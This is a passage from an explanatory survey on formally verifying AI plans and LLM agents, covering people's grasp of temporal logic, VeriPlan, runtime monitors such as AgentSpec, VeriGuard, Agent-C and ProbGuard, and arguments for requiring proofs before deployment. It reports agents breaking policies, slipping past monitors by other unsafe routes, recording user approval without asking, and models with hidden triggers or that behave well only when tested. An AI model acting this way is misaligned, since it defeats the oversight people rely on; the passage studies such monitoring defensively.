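The researchers showed some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since they were only slightly more confident when they were correct (an effect size of 0.09). Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

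The game was new to everyone and the training was short, so 45% is not an estimate of how well hospital staff would judge rules about their own wards. The specifications were small, with 17 to 49 symbols, and the opposing players never moved, so real specifications would often be harder to judge.

In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, in which people work through material instead of only reading it. They report an average accuracy of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who had no active learning, those who had it and those who also received feedback. The higher accuracy is encouraging, but active learning does not seem to explain it.

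Writing rules is harder than reading them, even for people with training. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) in a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study tested students from a logic course and researchers who had used or studied LTL.

| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, a year later |
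|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an LTL formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining an LTL formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without G or another operator for time, a formula describes only the first state. The hospital's rule would then only forbid the robot from starting in the isolation room with medicine. The robot starts in the pharmacy, so every plan would pass, including the isolation-room plan. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students forgot that *p* U *q* requires *q* to happen eventually. This requirement is also why the meatball formula rejects a menu without meatballs.

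These results weaken the contrast between experts and non-experts. Training helped, but researchers who knew LTL still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. Independent checks are therefore useful to experts too, and an expert's approval does not guarantee that a formula is correct.

### Showing people what a rule allows

People find it easier to judge a single run than a formula. Greenman and colleagues showed participants a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) and a sequence of states, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. The 57 students showed a misunderstanding of LTL in 64 of 513 answers (12%), and the researchers who took part did so in 4 of 116 (3%).

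A program can help users check a formula by generating example runs from it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one such tool, STL Debugger, which works out what a formula means and shows examples. The user writes a formula, inspects the examples and revises the formula if they differ from what was intended. The researchers used the tool to formalise dangerous traffic scenarios and found it helpful even though they had a background in logic, but this finding is based on their own experience rather than a controlled comparison.

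Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example runs and suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a single one is right. This could counteract people's tendency to approve whatever they are shown.

For the hospital, the most useful examples would be unwelcome plans that the rules still allow. If the system displays "Under these rules, the robot may carry medicine through the isolation room," the nurse can see that something is wrong without reading a formula or imagining every possible plan. A planner can generate such examples by searching for the optimal plan, or for several plans that use different rooms. It has no information about which plans the nurse would object to, so it may still miss the one that matters.

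### VeriPlan

Lee and colleagues built VeriPlan to let people without formal training take part in verification. A user goes through five steps:

1. The user describes the task and its rules in English, and GPT-4 writes a plan.
2. A rule translator, also based on GPT-4, turns the rules into formulas and displays them in English. The user ticks those that are right and can ask for new versions of the others. Rules without a tick play no part in the check.
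3. The user sets a slider for each rule, which determines how strictly the system enforces it.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan into the input language of the model checker PRISM. The system then uses PRISM and Storm to check the plan against the rules.
5. If the plan breaks a rule, the user and GPT-4 both learn which one, and GPT-4 tries again. After three failed attempts, the system asks the user to change the rules or their strictness.

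Twelve people took part in the evaluation. Each worked on two of three scenarios: escorting a family to a counselling session, cooking for a dinner party and planning a busy week. In each scenario, they used four versions of the system in random order. One version had all the features, one lacked the sliders, one lacked the rule translator and one was GPT-4 alone. They rated each version on seven-point scales after using it.

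Lee and colleagues compared the full system with each of the other versions using Dunnett's test, which is designed for comparisons with a single reference. The *p*-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions were equally good. A dash means the difference was not significant.

| Full system rated higher than… | Performance | Usefulness | Ease of use | Satisfaction |
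|---|---|---|---|---|
| version without sliders | – | 0.047 | – | – |
| version without rule translator | 0.0011 | 0.009 | – | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.0013 | 0.0257 | – | 0.0101 |

Participants found the full system better, more useful and more satisfying than GPT-4 alone, but not significantly easier to use. The *p*-values do not show how large these differences were. The evidence for the sliders is weak, because testing four scales could easily produce a single result just below 0.05 by chance.

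The "performance" scale measured how good participants thought the output was. Lee and colleagues did not report how many plans were correct, so the study cannot show that VeriPlan made plans safer. This matters because participants in a study by He and colleagues trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. People may rate a plan highly because it is correct, or because a system has told them it passed a check.

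The study also does not isolate the effect of the model checker. The translator and the sliders both depend on it, so the only version without a model checker also lacked those two features. Participants may have liked the full system mainly because they could correct its understanding of their request.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. In the version without the translator, the model checker still ran, but they could not confirm the rules. Five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had the rules wrong and they could not correct them. One said they would have to check every solution anyway because the constraints were wrong. This was sensible, since a check against the wrong rules saves the user no work.

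Participants also called the model checker a "safety net", which overstates the protection it provides. GPT-4 translated the rules into formulas and the plan into PRISM's language, so a mistake in either translation could lead to a false approval.

### When users can relax a rule

In VeriPlan, a rule with its slider set to 100% is hard, and the system rejects any plan that breaks it. At lower settings, the rule is soft, and a plan that breaks it can still count as valid, but the system notifies the user. However, VeriPlan draws a sample of the rules for each check, and softer rules are less likely to be included. The model checker does not test rules outside the sample, so the user gets no warning when a plan breaks one of them.

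One participant set two rules in the counselling scenario to 100% to protect the patients. The same participant set another rule, that nobody may travel without the counsellor, to 70%, saying they were trying to negotiate. In the scenario, however, this rule comes from the hospital's safety protocol. If a setting of 70% gives the rule a 70% chance of being in the sample, three in ten plans that break it would pass without a warning.

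Four participants did not understand what the percentages did. Six used the sliders to show the language model what to focus on. They raised the strictness of rules it had broken and lowered it for rules it had followed, which seems reasonable if the sliders control emphasis. But lowering a rule's strictness also makes the system less likely to check that rule the next time, and a new plan may break a rule that the previous one obeyed.

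When a plan is a fixed sequence of actions, checking a few more rules takes almost no time, so there is little reason to skip any. The system could check every rule on every plan and use the sliders only to decide how to respond to a violation. It could also leave out the slider for safety rules. One participant suggested a warning for rules that are too critical to change, and several considered the sliders less relevant in the hospital scenario because its rules were strict.

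Asking the user to change the rules after three failures creates another risk. The user may relax a rule because the task seems impossible, when the language model has merely failed to find a permitted plan. In Lee and colleagues' walkthrough of the counselling scenario, the first few attempts fail, and the user then relaxes the rule that only one person may travel with the counsellor at a time.

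Nobody had to relax that rule. The scenario is a version of the old puzzle about a farmer who has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The counsellor must not leave P3 alone with either P2 or P4, so P3 plays the part of the goat. Seven trips are enough:

| Trip | Direction | Who travels with the counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to the counselling room | P3 |
| 2 | back | nobody |
| 3 | to the counselling room | P2 |
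| 4 | back | P3 |
| 5 | to the counselling room | P4 |
| 6 | back | nobody |
| 7 | to the counselling room | P3 |

Trip 4 is the hardest to think of. One participant said they had never considered bringing people back to the waiting room until they saw it in one of the system's suggestions. There are only 2⁴ = 16 ways to distribute four people between two rooms, so a search-based planner would find this plan almost immediately. Before a system asks a user to relax a safety rule, it should run such a planner or prove that no permitted plan exists.

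### Trust and trustworthiness

Salehi Fathabadi argues in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (2026) that even a correct proof may not earn people's trust if they cannot see what it guarantees or if it does not address their concerns. In her example, doctors may distrust a medical system verified for accuracy and fairness because they do not understand how it reaches a diagnosis, and administrators may hesitate because they do not know who would be liable. She warns of "certification theatre", in which a system meets formal requirements but leaves people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability unanswered.

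Her position paper does not test these claims. They are plausible, but they concern trust, which is a person's attitude towards a system, rather than trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that attitude. He and his colleagues also distinguish trust from reliance, which is what people actually do with a system's output. Someone may distrust a plan and follow it anyway because the ward is busy.

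Users' trust in a plan may not match its correctness. Most participants in He and colleagues' study trusted the currency plan, which always failed. A nurse, on the other hand, may refuse to use a robot whose plans are valid and obey every rule. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) treats technical safety and social trustworthiness as two separate requirements that a system must meet before society will adopt it widely.

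Verification can make a system more trustworthy without changing anyone's attitude. If a model checker blocks the isolation-room plan, it protects patients even if the nurse has never heard of model checking. The objection shows only that a hospital should not expect a proof to persuade its staff. If they carry the medicine themselves, the proof has no practical benefit.

The objection is more serious when a guarantee leaves out something people are concerned about. If the nurse worries about infection and the hospital has verified only that the medicine arrives, her distrust is justified, and persuading her to trust the system would make matters worse. The hospital should ask about her concern before trying to reassure her, because it may be the missing rule.

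Salehi Fathabadi proposes involving the people affected in choosing what to verify, settling conflicts between their values, and interpreting the results. This could reveal missing rules. Some of her formal examples are less convincing. One formula requires every routing decision for a self-driving vehicle to come with a comprehensible explanation. A model checker can verify this only if someone has already determined which explanations are comprehensible, which requires a study with users.

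She also argues that trust should fall after failures and recover after good performance. For verified plans, how trust should change depends on what went wrong. If the robot stops at a closed pharmacy door, the proof may still be correct, but the model is incomplete. The nurse should then have less confidence in plans that involve that door, but not necessarily in plans for another part of the hospital.

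### What a verdict should tell the user

A green tick with the word "verified" would not help the nurse make this distinction. It might even increase trust beyond what the proof supports. Salehi Fathabadi asks for results that state what was proven, under what assumptions and with what confidence. For the hospital robot, a useful verdict might contain the following:

| Part | Text for the nurse |
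|---|---|
| Result | This plan takes the medicine to the ward by lift. |
| Rules checked | The robot never carries medicine through the isolation room. |
| Assumptions | The lift is working. The medicine is in the pharmacy. |
| Not checked | Whether the pharmacist has signed. Whether this is the right medicine for the patient. |

The nurse can confirm that the lift is working, ask the pharmacist about the signature, and object if a rule she expected is missing from the list.

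The list of things not checked will never be complete, because no program can list a rule that nobody has thought of. The list can include rules that the user mentioned but the system failed to formalise, and any rule that someone has relaxed or switched off. The hospital can add common omissions from past incidents. The verdict should also identify any rule that a language model translated if nobody has tested the translation on examples.

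A program should assemble this text from the checker's records, using fixed sentences that specialists have approved, because a language model's summary could hide an error, just as its paraphrase of a formula can. The text also has to be short, since one participant in He and colleagues' study found the plans far too detailed, and a nurse who sees the same long list before every delivery will soon stop reading it. Changes since the last delivery should therefore come first.

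The system should show a different message for each kind of failure. "This plan breaks a rule" means that the system should try another plan. "We have not found a plan" leaves open whether one exists, so the user has no reason yet to relax a rule. Only proof that no permitted plan exists gives the user a reason to request a rule change from someone with the authority to make it.

The hospital can test whether staff understand these messages. It could show them a verdict and several plans, including some that break rules not on the list of checked rules, and ask which plans the system would have stopped. Staff who expect it to stop every plan that breaks a rule trust the verdict too much, even if they say they are satisfied with it.

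## From a verified plan to safe execution

Even if the hospital robot's plan to deliver by lift is valid, optimal and consistent with the isolation-room rule, the delivery can still fail. The lift may break down after the check, so the world no longer matches the model. The gripper may close on nothing, so "Pick up" runs without its modelled effect. The software that sends the commands may hang. Or the robot may meet an obstacle and switch to a new plan that nobody has checked.

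The verified plan helps detect failed actions because it predicts the state after each one. After "Pick up", the robot should be carrying the medicine. If a weight sensor shows an empty gripper, the robot can stop in the pharmacy and try again. Catching the failure there matters because the moves are one-way, so a robot that reached the ward empty-handed could not go back. This check works only for facts that the model contains and a sensor can measure.

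After replanning, the new plan has to be checked from the robot's actual state. As with joined programs, the check also has to account for where the robot has already been, because a rule may depend on that.

A fault in the executing software is harder to deal with, because no check of the plan covers it.

### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

NASA's Remote Agent was an AI system that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998. It made plans on board, and a plan execution module carried them out. This module ran several processes in parallel, so it could have concurrency errors, which are faults that appear only when parallel processes take their steps in certain orders.

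Before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and Penix applied the model checker SPIN to the execution module (*Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, 2001). *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that this effort found five concurrency errors, which the developers acknowledged they would not have found by testing. The analysis took a lot of manual work because the researchers had to simplify the LISP code and translate it into SPIN's input language.

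Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999 and ran it for nearly a day. At 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to shut down as expected. According to SpaceDaily, parts of the software were still running, but the component that issues commands had stopped. The spacecraft was safe, and the team halted the experiment from the ground about nine hours later.

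JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* attributes the fault to a timing error when two parts of the program exchanged information. The error caused a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other and none can continue. Such errors are easy to make. Suppose process A looks for a message from process B, finds none and goes to sleep until B wakes it. The program fails only if B sends its message and wake-up signal after A has looked but before A is asleep, because the signal then has no effect and A never wakes.

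Nicola Muscettola, one of the NASA scientists involved, told McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never seen the bug. Even if every test had resembled the flight, a bug that appears once in a thousand runs would have about a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs. A model checker searches every order of steps that its model allows, so whether it finds a bug does not depend on luck.

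The error that caused the deadlock was in a part of the software that the researchers had not analysed with SPIN. A second effort after the flight identified it, and it had the same form as one of the five errors they had already found. Searching the rest of the code for that pattern after the first analysis could therefore have prevented the deadlock.

Better plan checks would not have helped, since the plan was not at fault. Smith, Holzmann and colleagues later used SPIN to check that the plans an onboard planner can produce have certain desirable properties (*Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, 2005). That guards against harmful plans, but the software that executes plans needs its own analysis.

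The team considered it safe enough to continue without fixing the bug. Remote Agent made a new plan and flew the spacecraft for six more hours that Friday, and NASA counted all the experiment's objectives as met. Unlike a car in traffic, Deep Space 1 could wait nine hours for a command from the ground.

### Checking actions as they happen

A runtime monitor is a program, separate from the agent, that checks actions during execution. It repeats three steps:

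1. **Observe.** It intercepts the agent's next action before it takes effect and reads any facts it needs, such as sensor values.
2. **Evaluate.** It adds the action to the trace, which is the record of everything so far, and tests whether the longer trace breaks a rule.
3. **Respond.** It allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

Suppose the robot may leave the pharmacy only after the pharmacist has signed for the medicine, but its plan omits the signature.

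| Proposed action | Trace so far | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | empty | allow |
| Pharmacy to lift | pick up | block, and substitute "ask for signature" |
| Pharmacy to lift | pick up, signature | allow |

The monitor does not need to know the plan in advance, so it also suits agents that choose one action at a time.

The monitor can enforce "never" rules because every violation happens at a definite step, and nothing later can undo it. No finite trace can refute an "eventually" rule such as F(medicine delivered), because medicine that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive in the next minute. A 20-minute deadline would make the rule refutable, but the monitor could only report the late delivery, not prevent it.

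For some "never" rules, a monitor can also step in too late to prevent a violation. Once a car is closer to an obstacle than its braking distance, every available action may end in a collision. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than "never collide", such as always keeping enough distance to brake.

### Rules for the next action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing monitor rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. If Bob is the user's son, the payment goes through. If the agent has picked a new colleague also called Bob, the user gets a chance to stop it. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined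 action or have a language model re-examine the decision.

In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks, and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios. Each check took milliseconds. Rules written by the language model OpenAI o1 did less well. For household robots, they had a precision of 95.56% but a recall of 70.96%, so they missed about 29% of the risks. They prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

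AgentSpec covers only the next action and only risks for which someone has written a rule. Its protection is weaker when it responds by asking the user, given that participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also checks one action at a time, but proves the checking code correct beforehand. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether an action is allowed, along with the function's preconditions and postconditions. After some tests, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its postconditions whenever its preconditions are met. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code.

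One VeriGuard benchmark uses an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients, where each user role may access only certain databases. VeriGuard made the right decision every time. On a benchmark of web tasks, its accuracy was 95.1% to 97.2%, depending on the language model.

During execution, however, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs. If it enters "doctor" for a user who is an administrator, the proved function will work correctly but apply a doctor's permissions to the administrator. A language model also writes the conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to confirm that they match what was intended.

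The table compares ways of responding to a violation, with results averaged over four types of attack on agents that use Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 42.1% of their original tasks.

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
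| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and stop the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

Feedback helps the agent finish its task, but only a hard stop reliably prevents the attack. But these results are weak evidence for the value of the proof. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. A language model that judged the actions directly also stopped every attack, although the agents then completed only 40.2% of their tasks.

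### Rules for the whole session

A monitor that enforces rules about the sequence of actions must take earlier actions into account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that does this. In one example, a customer-service agent may open an order only after it has looked up the customer, and the order must belong to that customer. If the language model generates a call to open the order before the lookup, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It repeats this until a call complies. If it reaches a limit first, it records an error instead of acting.

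To test a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace τ and uses the solver Z3 to check whether τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, where Ψ stands for the rules. The formula is satisfiable if some continuation of the trace satisfies the rules. If a call would open an order before the agent has looked up the customer, as the rules require, no continuation can satisfy them, so Agent-C rejects the call. A rule that every opened file must later be closed can always still be satisfied while the agent is working. Agent-C therefore tests this rule again when the agent tries to finish, and ends the session with an error if a file is still open.

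The continuation only has to be logically possible. If the rules require the robot to deliver any medicine it picks up but don't mention the lift, the solver will accept "Pick up" even when the lift is broken.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, and that every session that ends normally has obeyed all the rules. Their guarantee covers a whole session, whereas Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitors generally give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Agent-C's guarantee still depends on the rules and on truthful records. For example, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the user's approval. An agent that called this tool without asking the user would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose.

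The researchers also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which a simulated user tries to make the agent break a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden task in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to intervene before a violation becomes hard for an agent to avoid. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard counts how often the robot moved from one simplified state to another in recorded runs, and builds a Markov chain from these counts. The chain gives the probability that the rest of the current run will be safe, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a chosen threshold.

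Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen in 20% of recorded cases when the stove is on, and stays away too long in 30% of the times it leaves. While it is in the kitchen, the probability of a safe run is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%. Once it leaves, the probability falls to 70%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene as the robot leaves, ten minutes before it could break the rule.

In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning. For household robots, asking the language model to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the robots still completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without a monitor. Halting the robots instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but they completed fewer tasks than when the model was asked to reconsider.

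Of these systems, ProbGuard predicts furthest ahead but offers the weakest guarantee. Given enough recorded runs and some standard assumptions, its learned probabilities are likely to be within a set distance of the true ones, but this does not show that any particular run will be safe. Counts from earlier runs may also no longer be valid after the hospital updates the robot's language model or rearranges a ward.

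### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

A monitor that blocks everything prevents every unsafe action and delivers no medicine. A useful evaluation therefore has to count how many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule. For *n* tasks, the safe success rate is

SSR = (1/*n*) Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ),

where successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task *i*, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one rule on the way. If an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 25 of those 30, its success rate is 30% and its safe success rate is 5%.

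An agent's completion rate can be much higher than its rate of safe completion. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of language models and agent software on cases with built-in risks. The agents completed 93.73% of runs, but 70.65% of the completed runs were judged unsafe, so about 28% of all runs were completed without an unsafe verdict.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor improves the safe success rate on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. The monitor was itself a language model, which could reject an action and ask for a revision up to three times. The table compares agents without a monitor to agents whose monitor had the policy rules.

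| Model and domain | Success without monitor | Safe success without monitor | Success with monitor | Safe success with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, monitoring intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant actions, yet almost no task ended both safely and correctly. The agents turned to other unsafe routes. The 94.1% is also a rate per action, and a task can contain many actions. If an agent proposed ten unsafe actions and the monitor caught each one independently with that probability, at least one would get through in about 46% of tasks.

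Sah and colleagues call the overhead of monitoring a "verifier tax". In their data, agents with a monitor processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, but their overall success rate hardly changed. Safe success was close to zero with or without a monitor, so the monitor did not cause the problem, but it did not solve it either.

Agent-C performed much better on the same benchmark. Kamath and colleagues' utility measure, like the safe success rate, counts only tasks the agent completed within the rules.

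| Model and domain | Obeyed the rules without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

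With Agent-C, every agent obeyed the rules in every task, as the proof predicts. Utility rose most for the small model, which had broken the rules most often. Agent-C usually outperformed AgentSpec, although Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7% versus 35.8%).

A monitor that blocks violations can raise an agent's success rate, because some violations make the task impossible to complete. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which a forbidden action silently corrupts the stored data, after which the agent can no longer reach the correct result.

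The two τ-bench studies do not isolate the cause of their different results. Agent-C uses a logical solver and the full trace, whereas Sah and colleagues' monitor was a language model that kept no lasting record of the safety state. But the studies also used different agents and different simulated customers, and defined violations differently. Sah and colleagues tested only models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and note that much larger ones may respond differently to a rejected action.

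Dantas and colleagues note that the verifier tax rests on a single study and needs independent replication. They rated the evidence for nine main claims about the safety of language-model agents on GRADE, a scale of confidence in a body of evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. A hospital would therefore have to measure the safe success rate on its own deliveries, with the model and monitor it intends to use, rather than assume that 5% or 80% of them would end safely and correctly.

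## Whether verification should be required before deployment

A hospital that plans to measure how many deliveries end safely must also decide what to demand before the first one. The argument for demanding formal verification has four premises:

1. Some errors in plans are costly or impossible to undo.
2. Testing cannot show that such errors are rare enough.
3. The people who rely on the plans cannot judge them.
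4. Adequate formal checks exist.

If all four premises hold, it seems to follow that a plan should pass a formal check before anyone carries it out. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that doing nothing is safer than acting on an unchecked plan. This is usually true when a robot makes a routine medicine delivery, because a nurse can fetch the medicine instead. In a fire, a robot that waits for a proof may do more harm than one that follows an imperfect plan.

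### How much an error has to cost

A quick check is worthwhile even when errors only waste time. Suppose 3% of a language model's plans are faulty and staff lose 20 minutes to each faulty plan. The average loss is 36 seconds per delivery, and a validator takes about a second to prevent it.

Most of the effort in verifying a plan goes into writing and maintaining the domain model and the rules. Proving a planner correct takes far more effort. The stakes must be high enough to justify this work, so the first premise mainly determines how strong a check to require.

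The potential for harm also affects which claims to verify. An invalid plan or a broken safety rule can hurt a patient, but a valid, permitted plan that takes slightly longer than necessary only wastes a little time. A requirement based on harm would therefore seldom include a proof of optimality, except when the quantity to be minimized is itself dangerous, such as exposure to radiation.

### Three billion hours without a failure

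The second premise rests on a short calculation. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and the tests resemble real use. The probability of seeing no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−λ*T*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

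| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during testing raises the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The count starts again if engineers fix the fault, because the fixed program is a new one, and whenever a hospital switches to a newer language model.

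The lower rows matter because designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours, according to Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The paper examines two ways to avoid the long wait and rejects both.

One way to estimate a program's reliability is to extrapolate from the bugs that engineers have already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

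Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

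Testing is more promising for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that just meets the 10⁻⁹ target would run in testing for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure if it handles ten inputs per second in normal use, but only 1.32 years if it handles one per day. They warn that real-time systems are rarely so slow, and that a tester also needs time to check whether each answer is correct.

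A planner that outputs one plan per delivery is closer to the favourable case, and a validator can check its plans automatically. If the hospital can tolerate one faulty plan in 10,000, about 30,000 tests without a fault are enough, which take just over eight hours at one second each. The test tasks have to resemble real deliveries, including unusual ones, and the validator's domain model has to be correct.

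The second premise is therefore true of flight control but not of every planner. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

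The calculation also does not show that proof succeeds where testing fails. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can establish whether formal verification or redundant programs lead to fewer failures at such low rates, because it would need the same impossible number of hours. A proof excludes the faults it covers, but the domain model and the trusted base can still be wrong. Anyone who relies on a proof to claim one failure in a billion hours has to argue that the model and the trusted base are wrong less often than that.

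### Whether users can judge and checks exist

The third premise has some support, since participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones. The premise is weaker where specialists review every plan, although specialists make mistakes too.

The fourth premise depends on the domain. A hospital robot with a few known actions can have a domain model, and a validator can check each plan against it. An agent that browses the web or writes software has no comparable model. Dantas and colleagues found no approach for language-model agents that is sound and complete, scales to long tasks, captures what people meant and keeps the agent useful. They rated only 6 of the 38 studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias, with 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk. These agents still need checking, because none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% on a safety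 benchmark with 2,000 test cases.

If no adequate check exists, requiring one amounts to banning deployment. A ban may be right for some uses, but its supporters have to show that the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits lost.

### Proof as a condition for high-stakes AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, come closest to defending a strict precondition. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer would have to demonstrate that the system is safe.

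Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. In the hospital, these correspond to the domain model, the isolation-room rule and the model checker.

They also object that tests may not resemble real use, in which case the formula 3/λ no longer applies, however long the tests run. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model may contain a hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding, or it may behave well only because it recognises a test.

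Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for explicit models but a weaker one for formal proof, because engineers achieved the improvement with calculations and safety margins, without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

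"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not always require a proof for a safety guarantee. It also accepts a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable with enough computation. The paper argues that tests alone are insufficient for the most dangerous systems and that a guarantee needs an explicit world model.

An imperfect model weakens a safety guarantee. If a plan is proved safe for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the plan is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that lower bound is 99.6% for a plan of four steps but only 82% for a plan of 200. A hospital that relies on such proofs also has to estimate ε, which takes a very large number of tests when ε is very small. But thousands of plans can use the same model of a lift or door, so the hospital can test it once and keep improving it.

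#### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. Under its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs before they take effect.

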